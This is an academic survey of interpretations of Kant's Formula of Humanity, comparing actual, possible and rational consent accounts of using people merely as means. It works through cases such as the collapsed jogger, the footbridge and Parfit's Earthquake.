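Immanuela's case also raises a problem for the rule about outward actions. If she can experiment on a woman who has not consented without using that woman merely as a means, then the action can be performed without using anyone merely as a means, and the rule does not prohibit it. Kleingeld can avoid this by describing prohibited actions in terms of what the agent knows, as "experimenting on people without asking them", which Immanuela did not do, as far as she could tell. The word "stealing" already works like this, since taking someone's umbrella by honest mistake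 is not stealing.

A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy resembles Maleficent's. An elderly salesman believes his firm is hiding its newest sales leads from him to push him into retirement. The office manager has access to the list of leads, and he tells her that unless she gives it to him, he will reveal to everyone that she is a lesbian. He reasonably believes this would harm her. But nearly everyone in the office already knows, and company policy entitles every salesman to the list. She thinks the threat is a tasteless joke and gets him the leads.

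The manager knows what the salesman wants from her and why, and his threat has no influence on her, so she agrees freely. On the bare reading, he does not use her merely as a means. Kerstein notes that an agent-focused account can imply the opposite, because the salesman has good reason to think that he has coerced her. Kleingeld's account also implies the opposite, since the salesman plainly hasn't limited his use of the manager to what she consents to. One might reply, following Scanlon and Alec Walen, that he has shown a bad attitude but done nothing wrong. That reply fits the gangster better, because the gangster does what any customer does. The salesman tries to blackmail a colleague, which is wrong even though the attempt has no effect on her.

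### Presumed consent

Kleingeld's original treatment of the jogger case depended on denying that the passer-by uses the jogger. Schumski objected that this was the wrong approach and that Kleingeld should address the missing consent. Kleingeld does so in her 2024 reply, arguing that people who help someone who has collapsed may presume consent to resuscitation unless they find evidence such as a written refusal of treatment. Without such evidence, she thinks it is morally better to assume that people want to go on living than to roll dice or let everyone die who cannot prove that they want to live.

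Presumed consent covers only what the emergency requires. The would-be hero may presume that the jogger consents to being resuscitated, but not to making him famous. Kleingeld says he should not post pictures of her lying unconscious with his hands on her chest.

Presumed consent is not actual consent, since the jogger has agreed to nothing, and a defender of the bare reading could admit it only as an exception. Presumed consent fits more naturally into Kleingeld's account. A rescuer who would stop on finding a written refusal is following the jogger's will as far as he can discover it, which is close to making his use of her conditional on her consent. Still, Kleingeld's definition asks for *actual* consent, so she should either widen it or say that acting on a good presumption satisfies it. She also has to explain when a presumption is good, and her explanation appeals to what is morally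 best to assume about people, not to what anyone has agreed to.

Kerstein offers a harder emergency as a counterexample to actual consent accounts. A patient arrives at a hospital unconscious and badly injured. The physician judges that only an experimental treatment can save his life, so she enrols him in a study of a new technique for preventing blood loss. It seems implausible that she uses him merely as a means.

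In a footnote, Kleingeld replies that we should separate the treatment from the study. The physician may presume that the patient consents to the treatment if it is the only way to save him, but not that he consents to being a research subject. Researchers will ordinarily ask for that consent as soon as they can, and remove his data if he refuses. This reply works well when the only thing left to decide is what happens to the data. It works less well if the study also requires extra blood samples that do not benefit him, because deleting the results later does not undo that use of him. Kleingeld would be more consistent if she said that the physician may not take the extra samples until the patient can answer.

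Paul Formosa handles such cases by adding exceptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, using someone without his actual consent is using him merely as a means unless he is not competent to consent, rationally required to consent (perhaps to save his life), or rationally forbidden to consent (perhaps to becoming a slave). The physician does not use the unconscious patient merely as a means, because the patient is not competent to consent.

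The exception for incompetence is too broad, since it would also cover someone who robs an unconscious man. It needs a further condition on what one may do to people who cannot answer. The exception for required consent puts what a person has reason to agree to above what he does agree to, so the reading no longer rests on actual consent. The exception for forbidden consent is surely not meant to excuse slaveholders. Formosa presumably thinks that some uses are right or wrong regardless of what anyone agrees to, but then consent is no longer the test for those uses.

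### Exploitation by agreement

Presumed consent helps with people who cannot agree. Claudia Blöser's *On the Limits of Actual Consent* (April 2024) raises an objection about people who do agree but perhaps should not have been asked. As Kleingeld reports the argument, people can consent to being used merely as means, so requiring actual consent does not make a use permissible, even if the agent writes that requirement into her maxim. Blöser prefers a rational consent reading.

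In Blöser's first variation on the dictator case, the dictator is confident of finding enough willing utilitarians, so her maxim is to experiment only on people who consent. Kleingeld replies that Blöser has overlooked the words "as a matter of moral principle". The dictator is sparing herself the trouble of dealing with resistance, Kleingeld argues, and someone who really valued human beings as ends in themselves would not be a genocidal dictator.

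This is a good answer about the dictator, but the objection can be made without genocide. Suppose a researcher refuses on principle to experiment on anyone without consent, and she accepts an altruist's offer to undergo an experiment that will kill him. By Kleingeld's definition, she does not use him merely as a means. Kleingeld can still say that the researcher acts wrongly, because Kleingeld holds that avoiding mere use is not enough to make an action permissible and that people should not ask for consent to something that others ought not to agree to. But those who think that killing the volunteer clearly uses him merely as a means will want an account on which some duties hold even if the person to whom we owe them agrees to release us.

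Blöser also objects that Kleingeld cannot properly criticise exploitation and structural injustice, because people agree to work in sweatshops and to buy water from a seller who has raised the price enormously in an emergency. Kleingeld replies that such employers and sellers deliberately take advantage of people who have no other way to meet their basic needs. She argues that consent given under this kind of duress is not genuine, though she admits there is room for debate.

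After an earthquake, two sellers might each have the only water in their town, with one charging the usual price and the other fifty times as much. Both sellers' customers are desperate and have no alternative. If that is enough to invalidate consent, the seller charging the usual price doesn't have valid consent either, and a surgeon could never get it from a patient who will die without an operation. So the price must be what invalidates the consent, and deciding which prices do so requires a standard of fairness that the idea of consent does not provide.

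Turning to the sellers' maxims instead would not help Kleingeld. The overcharging seller acts from self-interest, but so does Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the regular price. Some people who charge as much as buyers will pay also respect consent on principle. Such a seller might refuse, on moral grounds, to take any money from an unwilling buyer, and still ask fifty times the usual price. Kleingeld could then object only that his buyers' consent is not genuine, which is the claim that needed support.

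Kerstein discusses a similar case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A mother cannot afford good schools for her children, and a rich man offers to pay for them if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and accepts. If coercing someone means threatening to make her worse off than she would have been without you, he has not coerced her. Kleingeld can condemn this arrangement without deciding whether the mother's consent is valid, because anyone who takes a slave adopts the principle of using her without asking. Kleingeld could not make this argument if the man offered the mother humiliating work that she was free to leave whenever she liked, because his use of her would depend on her continuing agreement. The objection would then be that he takes unfair advantage of her poverty.

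### The stranger's shade

A case from G. A. Cohen is troublesome because the use is so slight, unlike the serious uses disputed so far. A woman moves, without asking a stranger, so that his body blocks the light from her eyes. Kerstein thinks every actual consent account implausibly implies that she uses the stranger merely as a means. This includes Formosa's account, whose exceptions don't apply because the stranger is competent and reason neither requires nor forbids him to agree.

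Kleingeld can't easily deny that the woman uses the stranger, because in her reasoning he serves her end of keeping the light out of her eyes. Presuming his consent doesn't seem to help either. Consent is presumed for the jogger because nobody can ask the jogger, but the woman could ask the stranger. If she may presume that he wouldn't mind, then the man who borrowed his easygoing neighbour's ladder might say the same about his neighbour.

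A defender of the actual consent reading could accept that using a stranger's shadow without his consent is a tiny wrong, but then a prohibition without exceptions would require people to ask permission before standing in somebody's shadow. The better reply is that consent matters only where the person using another exercises some power over his body or belongings. A woman standing in a stranger's shadow exercises no such power, because he can walk away whenever he likes and she has no claim to stop him.

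Kleingeld could draw this reply from her 2024 work, which ties the prohibition to Kant's republican idea of freedom, on which being free means being independent of compulsion by another person's choice. She says there that the prohibition rules out taking coercive power over others and using them at one's own discretion. If that is its purpose, there is strong reason to object to the dictator and the slaveholder but none to object to the woman in the shade. But the three conditions of her definition don't mention power. If she added it, she would have to say which things a person is entitled to control, and the definition would then depend on an account of people's rights as well as on their consent.

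## Possible consent readings

The dictator's utilitarian prisoner agreed to her experiments, but his agreement seemed worthless because she would have ignored a refusal. Perhaps, then, whether a person consented matters less than whether they could have refused and whether refusing would have changed anything. O'Neill and Korsgaard are the main defenders of this idea.

### A real chance to refuse

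In *Between consenting adults*, O'Neill suggests that we use others when we act in ways that would always rule out their genuine consent or dissent. She includes dissent because someone's agreement means little if they had no way to refuse. On her account, those closely affected by a proposal can refuse it only if they can stop or change the action by withholding their consent and cooperation. Suppose a landlord asks his tenant whether he may show her flat to a buyer on Saturday. She can refuse if he would pick another day on hearing that she minds, but not if he would come on Saturday anyway, however politely he asked. O'Neill holds that someone who presses on despite a refusal is enforcing the proposal, and that any consent he then gets is spurious.

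The mugging fails this test. The passer-by knows what the man with the gun wants, and O'Neill notes that a maxim of coercion can be "brutally plain". But he gets her money whether or not she agrees, so she has no chance to refuse, and handing it over isn't consent. A mugger who was bluffing, and would have run off if she had shouted, also fails the test, because he has hidden from her the fact that she could refuse.

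Deception is harder to fit into this reading, because Kant's lender can refuse the loan, and then the borrower gets no money. But the lender can't refuse the borrower's real plan, because he doesn't know about it. O'Neill explains that a deceiver reveals some of his intentions, and that these point misleadingly to a plan the other person could accept. The borrower shows that he needs money and promises to repay it, as an honest borrower would, but he plans to keep it. So to have a chance to refuse a plan, a person must know what it is and have the power to stop it.

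O'Neill adds that coercion and deception rule out consent "in principle". The borrower couldn't tell the lender the truth and keep the same plan, since the plan works only while the lender is ignorant. By contrast, if a woman asks to borrow a car from a colleague with poor hearing and he misunderstands her, she can repeat the question more loudly and still borrow the car.

Possible and actual consent tests give different results when someone could have refused but never did anything that amounts to agreeing. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* makes the point with tacit consent, which a person may appear to give without really giving it. For example, a wedding photographer might announce that she will put some pictures on her website and ask anyone who minds to tell her. A guest who hears this but is distracted and says nothing has not consented, though he had a chance to refuse. That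 chance seems to be enough for wedding pictures, but it would not be enough for an operation, where most people think the surgeon has to wait for a yes.

O'Neill doesn't think any single list of requirements makes consent possible in all circumstances. Some conditions may always be necessary and others only in certain settings. One of her examples is prostitution. Social ostracism can leave a woman dependent on pimps and brothel keepers, so we may doubt that she was able to refuse, even if she and the client seem to have agreed freely and "it may not be the client who coerces". *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks* (Kahn 2014) adds that somebody may have made her consent impossible years earlier by kidnapping her. Kahn asks whether there is something like a statute of limitations, after which an old wrong no longer undermines new agreements, but leaves the question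 open.

O'Neill also rejects actual consent as the test partly because people can agree out of what Marxists call false consciousness, a mistaken picture of their own interests that their society has taught them. Kahn has since pointed out that this is also a problem for possible consent. A wife may have learned from childhood that wives do not refuse their husbands, even though her own husband would accept a refusal at once. She knows what he is asking and has the power to refuse, but it never occurs to her to do so.

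### Consent to the action and consent to the maxim

Korsgaard asks whether the other person can assent to the agent's way of acting. O'Neill and Hill ask whether the other person can agree to the agent's maxim. Hill adds that it does not matter whether the other person happens to adopt the agent's end.

Korsgaard describes the action in the false promise example as getting money through a promise the borrower means to break. The lender can't assent to this while he is fooled, and once he sees through the lie, there is no promise left for him to accept. She concludes that the nature of the action makes it impossible for him to assent to it.

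In O'Neill's version, the test applies to the borrower's principle, which is to borrow when he needs money and promise repayment that will never come. The lender may have heard of people who live by this principle, and may even have followed it himself. But he can't agree to it as the person being deceived, because it depends on his not knowing that the borrower is following it. In a later essay, O'Neill describes using another as a mere means as acting on a maxim that the other cannot also adopt. She thinks this amounts to acting on a maxim that one cannot will as a universal law. This links the Formula of Humanity to another of Kant's versions of the categorical imperative, the Formula of Universal Law, which requires us to act only on maxims that we could at the same time will everyone to follow. If everyone short of money made lying promises, no one would believe them and the borrower's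 plan would fail.

The surgeon who takes a healthy man's organs is a more difficult case for Korsgaard. Kleingeld points out that nothing in the nature of the surgeon's action prevents the man from consenting. If he were a radical altruist, he could agree to her using his organs to save five patients and thereby killing him, and her action would be the same. A lying promise is different because it stops being one if the other person knows about the lie. Since Korsgaard asks whether the victim *can* assent, not whether he does or would, Kleingeld concludes that on this version the surgeon doesn't use him merely as a means, even if he refuses. That can't be right, and Kant himself condemned lesser uses of people's bodies.

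In a note to *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn replies that for Korsgaard the agent's maxim determines what kind of action it is. A surgeon who would operate only on a willing donor and a surgeon who would operate on anyone with the right blood group are therefore performing different kinds of action, even if they make the same movements. A patient can't meaningfully consent to what the second surgeon is doing, because she would operate whatever he said. Kahn adds that a surgeon who goes ahead after a patient refuses is almost certainly acting on a maxim that fails the test.

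I think this would be a strange way to describe surgery if we only cared about what happens to the body, but we describe many other actions this way. Whether a man leaving a shop with a coat is buying or stealing it depends on more than his movements. So the reply succeeds, but it makes Korsgaard's version much more like O'Neill's, since both now depend on whether the agent's plan leaves room for a refusal. It also comes close to Kleingeld's own view. Kleingeld's surgeon must make the operation conditional on the patient's actual consent, while Korsgaard's must give him a real chance to stop it.

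Kleingeld's example of the drowning woman shows a problem with asking about maxims. The woman can't agree to the bystander's maxim of never helping anyone, although he isn't using her. O'Neill can avoid this problem by applying the test only where one person uses another, but then it doesn't cover the bystander's failure to help. Kahn accepts that possible consent can't explain duties to help others. He accepts that it can't explain duties to oneself either, since it is hard to see how a man contemplating suicide could deny himself the chance to refuse. He thinks explaining just our strict duties to other people would be a considerable achievement.

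### When something else prevents a refusal

The collapsed jogger cannot refuse anything. If the passer-by uses her, and using someone who cannot refuse is using her merely as a means, then he ought not to resuscitate her. Kerstein finds this conclusion wildly implausible.

A defender of the test could reply that the jogger can't refuse because she has collapsed, which the passer-by didn't cause, whereas the liar and the mugger take away their victims' chance to refuse. The test could then blame only agents who themselves make consent impossible. But this version would excuse a second wrongdoer who finds the victim already incapacitated. Suppose a thief drugs a traveller, takes his wallet and runs. Another man then uses the unconscious traveller's thumbprint to send himself money from the traveller's phone. The second man did nothing to make the traveller unable to refuse, but he clearly uses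 him merely as a means.

Kahn's discussion of the hypnotised cab driver offers a better answer. Kerstein argues that the unsuspecting passenger doesn't use the driver merely as a means, although the driver can't refuse, and that the possible consent reading is therefore mistaken. Kahn replies in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* that Kerstein tests the driver's situation, whereas O'Neill and Korsgaard test the agent's maxim. A passenger who would look for another cab if the driver objected has left room for a refusal, even if someone else has made the driver unable to refuse. Kahn also remarks in a note that the driver is unable *not* to consent, which is different from being unable to consent. This distinction doesn't help O'Neill, who doesn't count agreement as genuine when refusing is impossible.

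The agent's maxim also explains how the passer-by differs from the man with the phone, without asking who caused the incapacity. The passer-by would stop if he found a written refusal, or if the jogger came round and pushed him away. The man with the phone would carry on whatever the traveller had written, and he is counting on the traveller not to wake up.

However, a more scrupulous thief might rob only unconscious people and spare anyone carrying a written refusal. His plan allows for refusal as much as the passer-by's does. The difference is that the passer-by has good reason to think the jogger would want to be alive, while the thief has no reason to think his victims want to be poorer. Explaining the difference this way appeals to presumed consent, so possible consent theorists need that idea for emergencies just as Kleingeld does.

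Kahn is also only partly right that O'Neill's test is about the agent. O'Neill explains when refusing is possible in terms of what the affected people are able to do, and her remarks on prostitution concern a woman who may be unable to refuse even if her client isn't coercing her. If only the client's maxim mattered, he would pass the test as long as he would leave when asked, no matter what the pimp had threatened. O'Neill could account for both the agent's maxim and the other person's ability to refuse by saying that an agent who leaves room for refusal must also take reasonable care to find out whether the other person is free to refuse. This would require more of the client than of the cab passenger, because the client has plenty of reason to wonder whether the woman is free to refuse, while the passenger has no reason to suspect that the driver has been hypnotized.

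### Surprises and life-saving lies

Korsgaard holds that people cannot assent to any kind of deception, so on her version the man planning the surprise party uses his sister-in-law merely as a means.

O'Neill's test allows more here, because she applies it only to an agent's most basic maxims. Kahn notes that this is a change from her first book. She made it because nobody can give others the chance to agree to every detail of what he does. She says that the jokes and surprises in which friends show affection "do not count as deceptions". The same behaviour could be fraud, serious disrespect or unacceptable paternalism if it were done on a different maxim.

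Kahn admits that some readers will find this sophistical, since it raises the question of when a deception is really a deception. But he thinks the question is a good one, and says Kant asks it too in his lectures. Kant says there that joking lies are not immoral if nobody takes them to be true. The sister-in-law, however, does take the lie to be true, and the plan would fail if she didn't.

The trouble with O'Neill's answer is that it depends on which of an agent's maxims is basic. The husband can say that his basic maxim is to give his wife a happy birthday and that the lie is a detail. But a borrower who needs money for his daughter's operation might say that his is to look after his daughter, and that the lying promise is a detail. O'Neill wouldn't accept this. She could point out that the borrower lies about what the lender is deciding, whether to part with his money for good, while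 the husband's lie influences only what his sister-in-law tells his wife that afternoon. This distinction is sensible, but it excuses the husband because his sister-in-law loses so little by his lie, even though she has no more chance than the lender to refuse her part in the plan.

The lie in Parfit's example saves the life of the person who hears it. Unless you lie to her, she will learn that a certain man has committed a murder. She couldn't hide this from him, and he would kill her as well. You can't ask whether she would like you to lie, because the question would reveal what the lie is meant to hide. O'Neill can say that your basic maxim is to save her life, which is more convincing here than in the party case because your only purpose is to help the person you are lying to. Korsgaard can't defend the lie this way, because it fails her test whatever its purpose.

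Korsgaard accepts that her test condemns some permissible lies. In Kant's example, a murderer comes to your door looking for a friend you have hidden. On her view, the Formula of Humanity forbids lying to him but the Formula of Universal Law permits it. A murderer who hides his purpose assumes that you don't know it, so he would still believe your answer even if everybody lied to murderers. She concludes that the Formula of Humanity sets the standard for dealings among people of good will, which she calls ideal theory, and the Formula of Universal Law determines what we may do in a world that also contains malicious and selfish people.

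Pallikkathayil, in *Deriving Morality from Politics* (2010), objects that this undermines the Formula of Humanity's status as a principle of practical reason. Kahn replies that if such a principle has to apply under all conditions, the objection is true but uninteresting, because ideals are useful in many fields even where they don't strictly apply. This reply seems too quick, because Kant uses the formula to condemn a man who cheats his lender, so he evidently means it for people who live among cheats.

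Even when restricted to people of good will, the test still forbids some lies that may seem justified. Suppose a paramedic is freeing a woman from a crushed car when she asks about her husband in the next seat. He is dead, but the paramedic fears that the shock would kill her, so he says that someone is looking after her husband. Everyone in this case means well. Some people think that the paramedic should tell the truth regardless, but those who disagree must give up Korsgaard's test even as an ideal.

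### Justified force

A police officer arresting a burglar doesn't let him avert the arrest by refusing. On a simple possible consent test, she therefore uses him merely as a means, if she uses him at all. Pallikkathayil argues that this verdict is implausible in itself and conflicts with Kant's political philosophy, which allows force in at least four situations. People may defend themselves and their possessions where there is no state and no prospect of founding one. They may compel others to leave this "state of nature" and live together under public law. Officials may use force to uphold the law and to punish those who break it.

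Kahn answers on O'Neill's behalf that force is not the basic maxim of someone who defends herself or of an official who enforces a law. This alone runs into the same difficulty as the surprise party, because muggers seldom threaten people for the sake of it, so force is seldom their basic maxim either. Kahn's better point is that O'Neill thinks consent is possible only under certain background conditions, and force may be needed to secure them. Police and courts can help make consent possible, because if nobody stopped robbers or enforced contracts, people would often have to agree to whatever the strongest person in the neighbourhood proposed.

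This is a good reason to have police, but the burglar still can't refuse to go with them. O'Neill would have to change her test to permit coercion that protects people's ability to consent, and the changed test would need a further limit. In one of Kleingeld's examples, an officer frames an innocent man to prevent riots, which she says is using him merely as a means. Riots do at least as much as burglars to destroy the conditions under which people can refuse things, so the officer could claim to be protecting everybody's ability to consent. One could answer that fair trials are among those conditions too. But if the fraud never came to light and the riots would have been terrible, it is doubtful that sparing the man would protect people's ability to consent better overall. The natural objection to framing him is that he has a right not to go to prison for something he didn't do.

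Arrest is also a problem for Kleingeld's own account, since burglars don't actually consent to it. She denies that the officer uses the burglar, and adds that holding criminals legally accountable is consistent with their status as persons. For further questions, she refers readers to Kant's republican political theory and his justification of legal coercion. In that theory, the state's right to coerce rests on the citizens' consent to law. The burglar, as a citizen, shares in making the law under which the officer arrests him, so the officer isn't simply imposing her own will on his.

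This kind of consent is very different from the mason's agreement to build a house. Few citizens agree to the laws under which they live, and Kant doesn't require that they do. He calls a public law unjust if it would be impossible for an entire people to agree to it. If Kleingeld appealed to this standard, she would be relying on actual consent between individuals and on possible consent between citizens and the state. She might defend the difference by saying that a state could not exist if each person had to agree to each law, whereas a builder can always find another mason. Even so, the burglar can't avert his arrest just because he could, as one of the people, agree to a law against burglary. If consent to law justifies the arrest, O'Neill's requirement that people be able to stop what others do to them can't apply to the arrest.

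Pallikkathayil considers a stronger requirement than possible consent, which only requires the agent to let the other person signal yes or no. "Meaningful consent" also requires the agent to act on the signal. Kahn finds this distinction unhelpful for three reasons. First, a murderer who asks whether he may shoot you, and shoots you when you say no, has let you signal, so the weaker requirement doesn't rule out force and her examples of justified force are no objection to it. Second, O'Neill and Korsgaard never meant anything so weak. Third, if possible consent were already too strict, meaningful consent would be stricter still. He is right on all three points, but they don't resolve the problem of the burglar's arrest.

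In Pallikkathayil's window example, someone looks out to see whether people in the street are wearing coats, and one passer-by signals to him to stop. Pallikkathayil thinks he may go on looking, because people in a public street have no general claim to decide who sees them. She uses the case to argue that the test is too strict even among people of good will. Kahn replies that the passer-by could at most require the observer not to look at *her*, and that an ideally good person wouldn't mind such a glance. He also argues that having a right to do something doesn't make it morally permissible. For example, we have a right to stare at a disfigured stranger in a coffee shop, but respect requires us to look away.

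The coffee shop example illustrates the difference between rights and permissibility well, but it is a weaker defence of the test. Anyone can understand the stranger's reason for minding. Someone who objects to a glance at her coat may have no such reason, and then it seems the observer can carry on without wronging her. Kahn's claim that an ideal person wouldn't mind relies on a view about which objections are reasonable, and O'Neill's and Korsgaard's tests don't supply one.

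Pallikkathayil proposes to begin with rights instead. On her account, one person treats another as a mere means if and only if the first violates the second's rights or expresses a denial that the second has equal standing as a human being. Following Kant, she holds that people's rights are indeterminate and unenforceable in the state of nature and that only a system of public law can settle them. If apples from one neighbour's tree fall on the other side of the fence, taking them can count as theft only once someone has decided who owns them. So in many cases we can tell who is using whom merely as a means only after political institutions have settled what people may demand of each other.

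This explains why the officer may arrest the burglar but may not frame the innocent man, and why a passer-by can't veto a glance from a window. It is less clear that we need a legal system to condemn the mugger or the surgeon. If two castaways land on an island without a government and one cuts out the other's kidney while he sleeps, we don't need a statute to know that this is wrong. Pallikkathayil can answer that the attacker has denied the other man's equal standing, which her account forbids even where there is no law. She needs the same prohibition to condemn slavery in countries whose laws allow it. But the more wrongs this prohibition has to cover, the more we need to know what counts as denying someone's equal standing. In the castaway's case, one plausible answer is that his attacker gave him no chance to refuse.

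## Rational consent readings

On a rational consent reading, the sleeping castaway's case depends on whether he had good enough reasons to let the other man take his kidney. He may well have had them if the other man would have died without it. It does not matter in itself that he was asleep and had no chance to refuse. Parfit proposed the best-known version of this reading in his Berkeley lectures, *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), and developed it in *On What Matters* (2011).

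Parfit thinks that O'Neill and Korsgaard give people too much say over how others treat them. A reviewer may advise a publisher to reject a book without asking the author, and a man may marry the woman his friend loves without asking the friend. When an act affects several people, we can seldom let more than one of them decide what happens, and there may be nothing that all of them would accept. In that case, if each had a veto, whatever we did would be wrong.

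Parfit therefore takes Kant's "cannot possibly" in a common everyday sense. Someone who says that she can't possibly agree to a proposal usually means that she has decisive reasons to turn it down, not that nobody asked her. Parfit grants that the false promise fits the other reading better, since the lender doesn't know what is happening. But Kant then calls robbery a clearer case, and people usually know when someone is robbing them. Parfit also thinks that Kant's remark about containing the end would be pointless if the test were whether people had a choice. If we were leaving the decision to the other person, we wouldn't need to ask whether she could share our aim. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent* (2011) notes, however, that the Formula of Humanity states no principle about consent. Parfit draws the principle out as an implication.

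### Reasons to agree

In the lectures, the principle is that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010) quotes the later wording from *On What Matters*, under which it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they would lack sufficient reasons to consent in the "act-affecting" sense.

A person has sufficient reasons to do something when she has no stronger reasons against it. She can have sufficient reasons for each of two incompatible options, as people often do when they choose between two good jobs. The principle forbids an act only if her reasons for refusing it are decisive, meaning so strong that agreeing would be a mistake. Parfit also assumes that she knows the relevant facts. If walnuts would kill a man who doesn't know he is allergic to them, he has a decisive reason not to eat them, although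 eating them might be rational given what he believes.

On Parfit's objective view, reasons come from facts about what is worth doing or caring about, not from what a person happens to want. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry give the example of taking a splinter out of a child's hand. On a desire-based view, an adult has a reason to do this because he wants her not to be in pain, or would want that if he considered all the facts. On Parfit's view, her pain is itself the reason, so even an adult who doesn't care about her has a reason to remove the splinter.

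The principle would be unworkable without this view. Suppose people could rationally agree only to what was good for them or helped them get what they wanted. Then whenever people's interests conflicted, there would be someone who could not rationally agree to each option, so every option would be wrong.

Parfit thinks we can respond to our reasons from our own point of view or from an impartial one, on which everybody's well-being matters equally. There is often no exact truth about how strong these reasons are compared with each other. So a person often has sufficient reasons to do either what is best for herself or what is best overall, and she could rationally do either.

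A person consents to an act in the act-affecting sense if she would let it go ahead were the choice hers, whether or not she says yes. In the mugging, the passer-by held at gunpoint has every reason to say "take it", but only because refusing would get her hurt. If she could decide what the mugger does, she would have decisive reasons to make him put the gun away and leave. So the principle condemns the mugging even though she was sensible to hand over the money.

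### A life or a leg

In Parfit's Earthquake case, you and a stranger named Black are trapped in wreckage that is slowly collapsing. The rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg.

If the choice were yours, you could rationally have the rescuers save your leg, since that would be much better for you. You could also rationally have them save Black, because it would be reasonable to care about her as much as about yourself, and dying is much worse than losing a leg. If the choice were Black's, she could rationally choose to live. But if she is young and can expect a good life, she could not rationally choose to die so that a stranger could keep a leg. Saving Black is therefore the only act to which you could both rationally consent, so the rescuers ought to save her, even if you shout at them to save your leg.

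This answer is surely right, but it counts less against O'Neill than it seems to. The rescuers don't use you for anything when they save Black, so a test that applies only to using people gives you no veto. Parfit's principle covers all the ways people treat each other. He takes it to be part of what Kant means by treating people as ends, and he separately defines using someone *merely* as a means by the user's attitude.

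The case is also easy because the stakes are so unequal. Suppose you and Black each stood to lose a leg, and the rescuers could save only one. Neither of you would make things better overall by giving up your own leg. If neither of you could rationally make that sacrifice, the rescuers would act wrongly whichever leg they saved. Parfit can avoid this result because he thinks you could rationally care about Black as much as about yourself. But if sacrifices can be rational so easily, the principle will also permit many sacrifices that other people impose.

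### Killing one to save five

Parfit describes three cases in which saving five people means that a sixth, whom he calls White, dies. In the first, White is on one rock and the five are on another, the tide is rising, and the lifeboat can reach only one rock in time. In the second, a runaway train is heading for a tunnel where it would kill the five, and a bystander can switch it into another tunnel, where it would kill White. In the third, White is standing on a bridge above the track, and the bystander can open a trapdoor under her by remote control, so that she falls in front of the train and triggers its automatic brake. Philosophers call this third kind of case a footbridge case.

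Almost everyone thinks a rescuer may send the boat to the five, and most people think the bystander may divert the train but may not drop White onto the track. In the tunnel, her death is a side effect of diverting the train, while on the bridge the bystander kills her as a means of stopping it. One would expect Kant's prohibition on treating persons merely as means to forbid this killing, if it forbids anything.

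Parfit argues that his principle permits the bystander to open the trapdoor, killing White to save the five, even if she is begging him not to. If White were in charge of the lifeboat, she could rationally save the five and drown. She could also rationally divert the train towards herself, because dying that way would be no worse for her. On the bridge, she could rationally jump, since she has no reason to prefer dying as a side effect of saving the five to dying as a means of saving them. Parfit concludes that if she could rationally kill herself to save them, she could rationally consent to the bystander's killing her to save them.

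White also has sufficient reasons not to jump, so she could rationally refuse. But the principle is satisfied as long as she has sufficient reasons to agree, even if her reasons to refuse are also sufficient. This is the reading's main weakness as an account of Kant's prohibition, because we normally think that when someone could reasonably decide either way about her own life, the decision is hers.

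The surgeon's healthy victim is in much the same position as White, since he could rationally give his life to save the other five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for Ronald Green's 2001 proposal that we use people merely as means when we use them in ways they could not also impartially accept. Some would say that the healthy man could impartially accept dying so that five others can live.

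The man has a good reason to refuse a general policy of taking organs, because it would make people afraid to go to hospital. A defender might call this reason decisive, but it has little force against one surgeon who is sure to keep her secret. The problem also arises when nobody dies. It is not irrational to give a kidney to a stranger, as some people do. So the principle gives us no objection to a surgeon who, to save a stranger's life, takes a kidney from a patient who came in to have his tonsils out and told her he wanted to keep both kidneys.

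### Agreeing to go unasked

One could object that White could rationally jump but could not rationally agree to someone dropping her without her consent. Parfit needs a similar point for some of Kant's examples. A woman might be happy to give money to a robber who is much poorer than she is, but she could not rationally agree to being forced to hand it over. But if people could never rationally agree to be treated in a way they had not consented to, all such treatment would be wrong, and everyone would get back the veto that Parfit wanted to deny them.

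He answers by revising the principle to condemn treating people in ways to which they could not rationally have given *unconditional consent in advance*, meaning consent that they cannot later withdraw. Even if a rapist were right that his victim could rationally have had sex with him, she would hardly ever have had sufficient reasons to agree beforehand to sex that she did not want when the time came, because the nature of sex depends so much on whether the people involved consent to it. But before there were anaesthetics, patients facing painful surgery could sensibly tell the surgeon to carry on whatever they screamed, since they knew that pain would distort their judgment. And in Earthquake, you could sensibly tell the rescuers to save Black even if you later changed your mind, because it might be dangerous for them to stop halfway, and changing your mind would not make losing the leg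 much worse.

Parfit's argument about the bridge works only if being killed there is more like losing the leg than like rape. That is plausible if we consider only the years of life White loses, which are the same whether she jumps or falls. But people also care about who decides what happens to their bodies. If the bystander opens the trapdoor, he takes White's life instead of letting her decide whether to give it. This could give her a decisive reason to refuse him, in which case the principle would condemn the killing.

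One would then have to explain why you have no such reason in Earthquake, where you may also lose part of your body against your will. The obvious explanation is that the rescuers only fail to help you, whereas the bystander does something to White that only White has a right to permit. This explanation is good, but it relies on a claim about rights that does not come from the Consent Principle.

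### What Parfit leaves to other principles

Parfit says that the common view that killing White is wrong may be right, but that its defenders have to explain the wrongness in some other way. He suggests the Harm Principle, on which harming people without their consent is wrong unless it is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm is not out of proportion to that aim. This principle alone doesn't settle the footbridge case, because one still has to decide whether one death is out of proportion to saving five lives.

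Susan Wolf objected that Parfit's reading leaves out respect for people's autonomy, a Kantian idea that often rules out doing things to them without their actual consent. In *Responses*, Parfit denies this. He thinks many acts are wrong because people do not actually consent to them, even though they could rationally have consented. To cover these acts, he proposes the Rights Principle, under which everyone has rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent.

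Violating the Consent Principle is sufficient to make an act wrong, but an act that satisfies it may still be wrong for another reason. The footbridge case therefore doesn't refute the principle, though it does show that rational consent can't explain everything Kant's prohibition ought to forbid. If the Rights Principle explains why the surgeon may not take the healthy man's organs, it can presumably also explain what is wrong with the mugging and the false promise, so it is unclear how much the Consent Principle contributes.

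*On What Matters* considers a more general form of this doubt, as *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* reports. The objection is that the principle, even if true, is superfluous, because the facts that explain why people could not rationally consent are what matter morally, rather than the fact that they could not. When a man breaks someone's arm for fun, for example, the pain and the injury make the act wrong, and it adds little to say that the victim could not rationally have agreed to them.

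The objection is convincing when there is only one victim. The principle is more useful in Earthquake, because both people face a serious loss. Asking what each person could rationally accept lets us compare the losses and see that only one loss is too much to ask. Parfit thinks the principle is most useful when an act affects several people, which he says is true in most important cases.

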